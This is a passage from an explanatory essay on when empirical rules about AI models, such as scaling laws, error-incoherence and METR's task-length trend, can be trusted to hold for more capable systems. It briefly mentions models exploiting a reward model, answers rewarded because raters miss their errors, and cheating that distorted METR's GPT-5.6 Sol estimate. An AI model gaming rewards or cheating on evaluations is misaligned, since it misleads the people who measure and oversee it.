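Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only when a task has a known correct answer, and they believe that none of their tasks significantly rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that when developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting error will come to dominate as models become more capable. Their results are therefore no reason to worry less about a model that competently pursues a badly chosen score, as happens when a model learns to exploit a reward model during training.

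The study weakens the assumption that more capable models pursue goals more consistently. But the largest Qwen3 model it tested had 32 billion parameters, and the other models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers' prediction that advanced AI will fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents is only as secure as their assumption that a trend in small systems will continue in large ones.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

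Together, the arguments and experiments suggest four questions about any rule that someone wants to apply to a more capable system:

1. Does anyone know why it works?
2. How far beyond the data does it have to reach?
3. Does training push against it?
4. Does its yardstick still measure anything?

If we know why a rule holds, we can tell when to stop trusting it. For example, models had to write out long chains of reasoning because the number of layers in a pass was fixed, so a design that reuses its layers is a reason to check that rule again. Researchers can test a proposed cause by removing it, as Tseng and colleagues did when they changed KataGo's network. Without a known cause, a rule can fit the data well and still fail, as Kaplan's rule for dividing a training budget did.

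A small error in a rule grows as people extend the rule further beyond its data, as it did with Kaplan's scaling law. A change of method may matter more than how far the rule is extended. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss reached far beyond its data, but the company used the same methods throughout. Adding reinforcement learning or loops can make a model differ more from the models the rule was based on than a much larger increase in size would.

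Developers work hard to remove some limits and have no reason to remove others. They want models to do more in a single pass and to help novices more, so rules based on weakness there are unlikely to last. Training can also work against a rule without anyone intending it, as when raters reward answers whose mistakes they can't see. By contrast, developers gain nothing from a model that guesses a missing date in a prompt instead of asking for it. A rule that training works against needs frequent checks on new models, however well it has held so far.

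A measure can stop working before the trend it tracks ends. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating that the estimate could no longer show whether the trend had continued. Error-incoherence is still easy to calculate, but a rise in it may mean only that a model fails less often. One check is to ask whether ordinary improvement and the feared change would produce different numbers. If they wouldn't, more data of the same kind won't help tell them apart.
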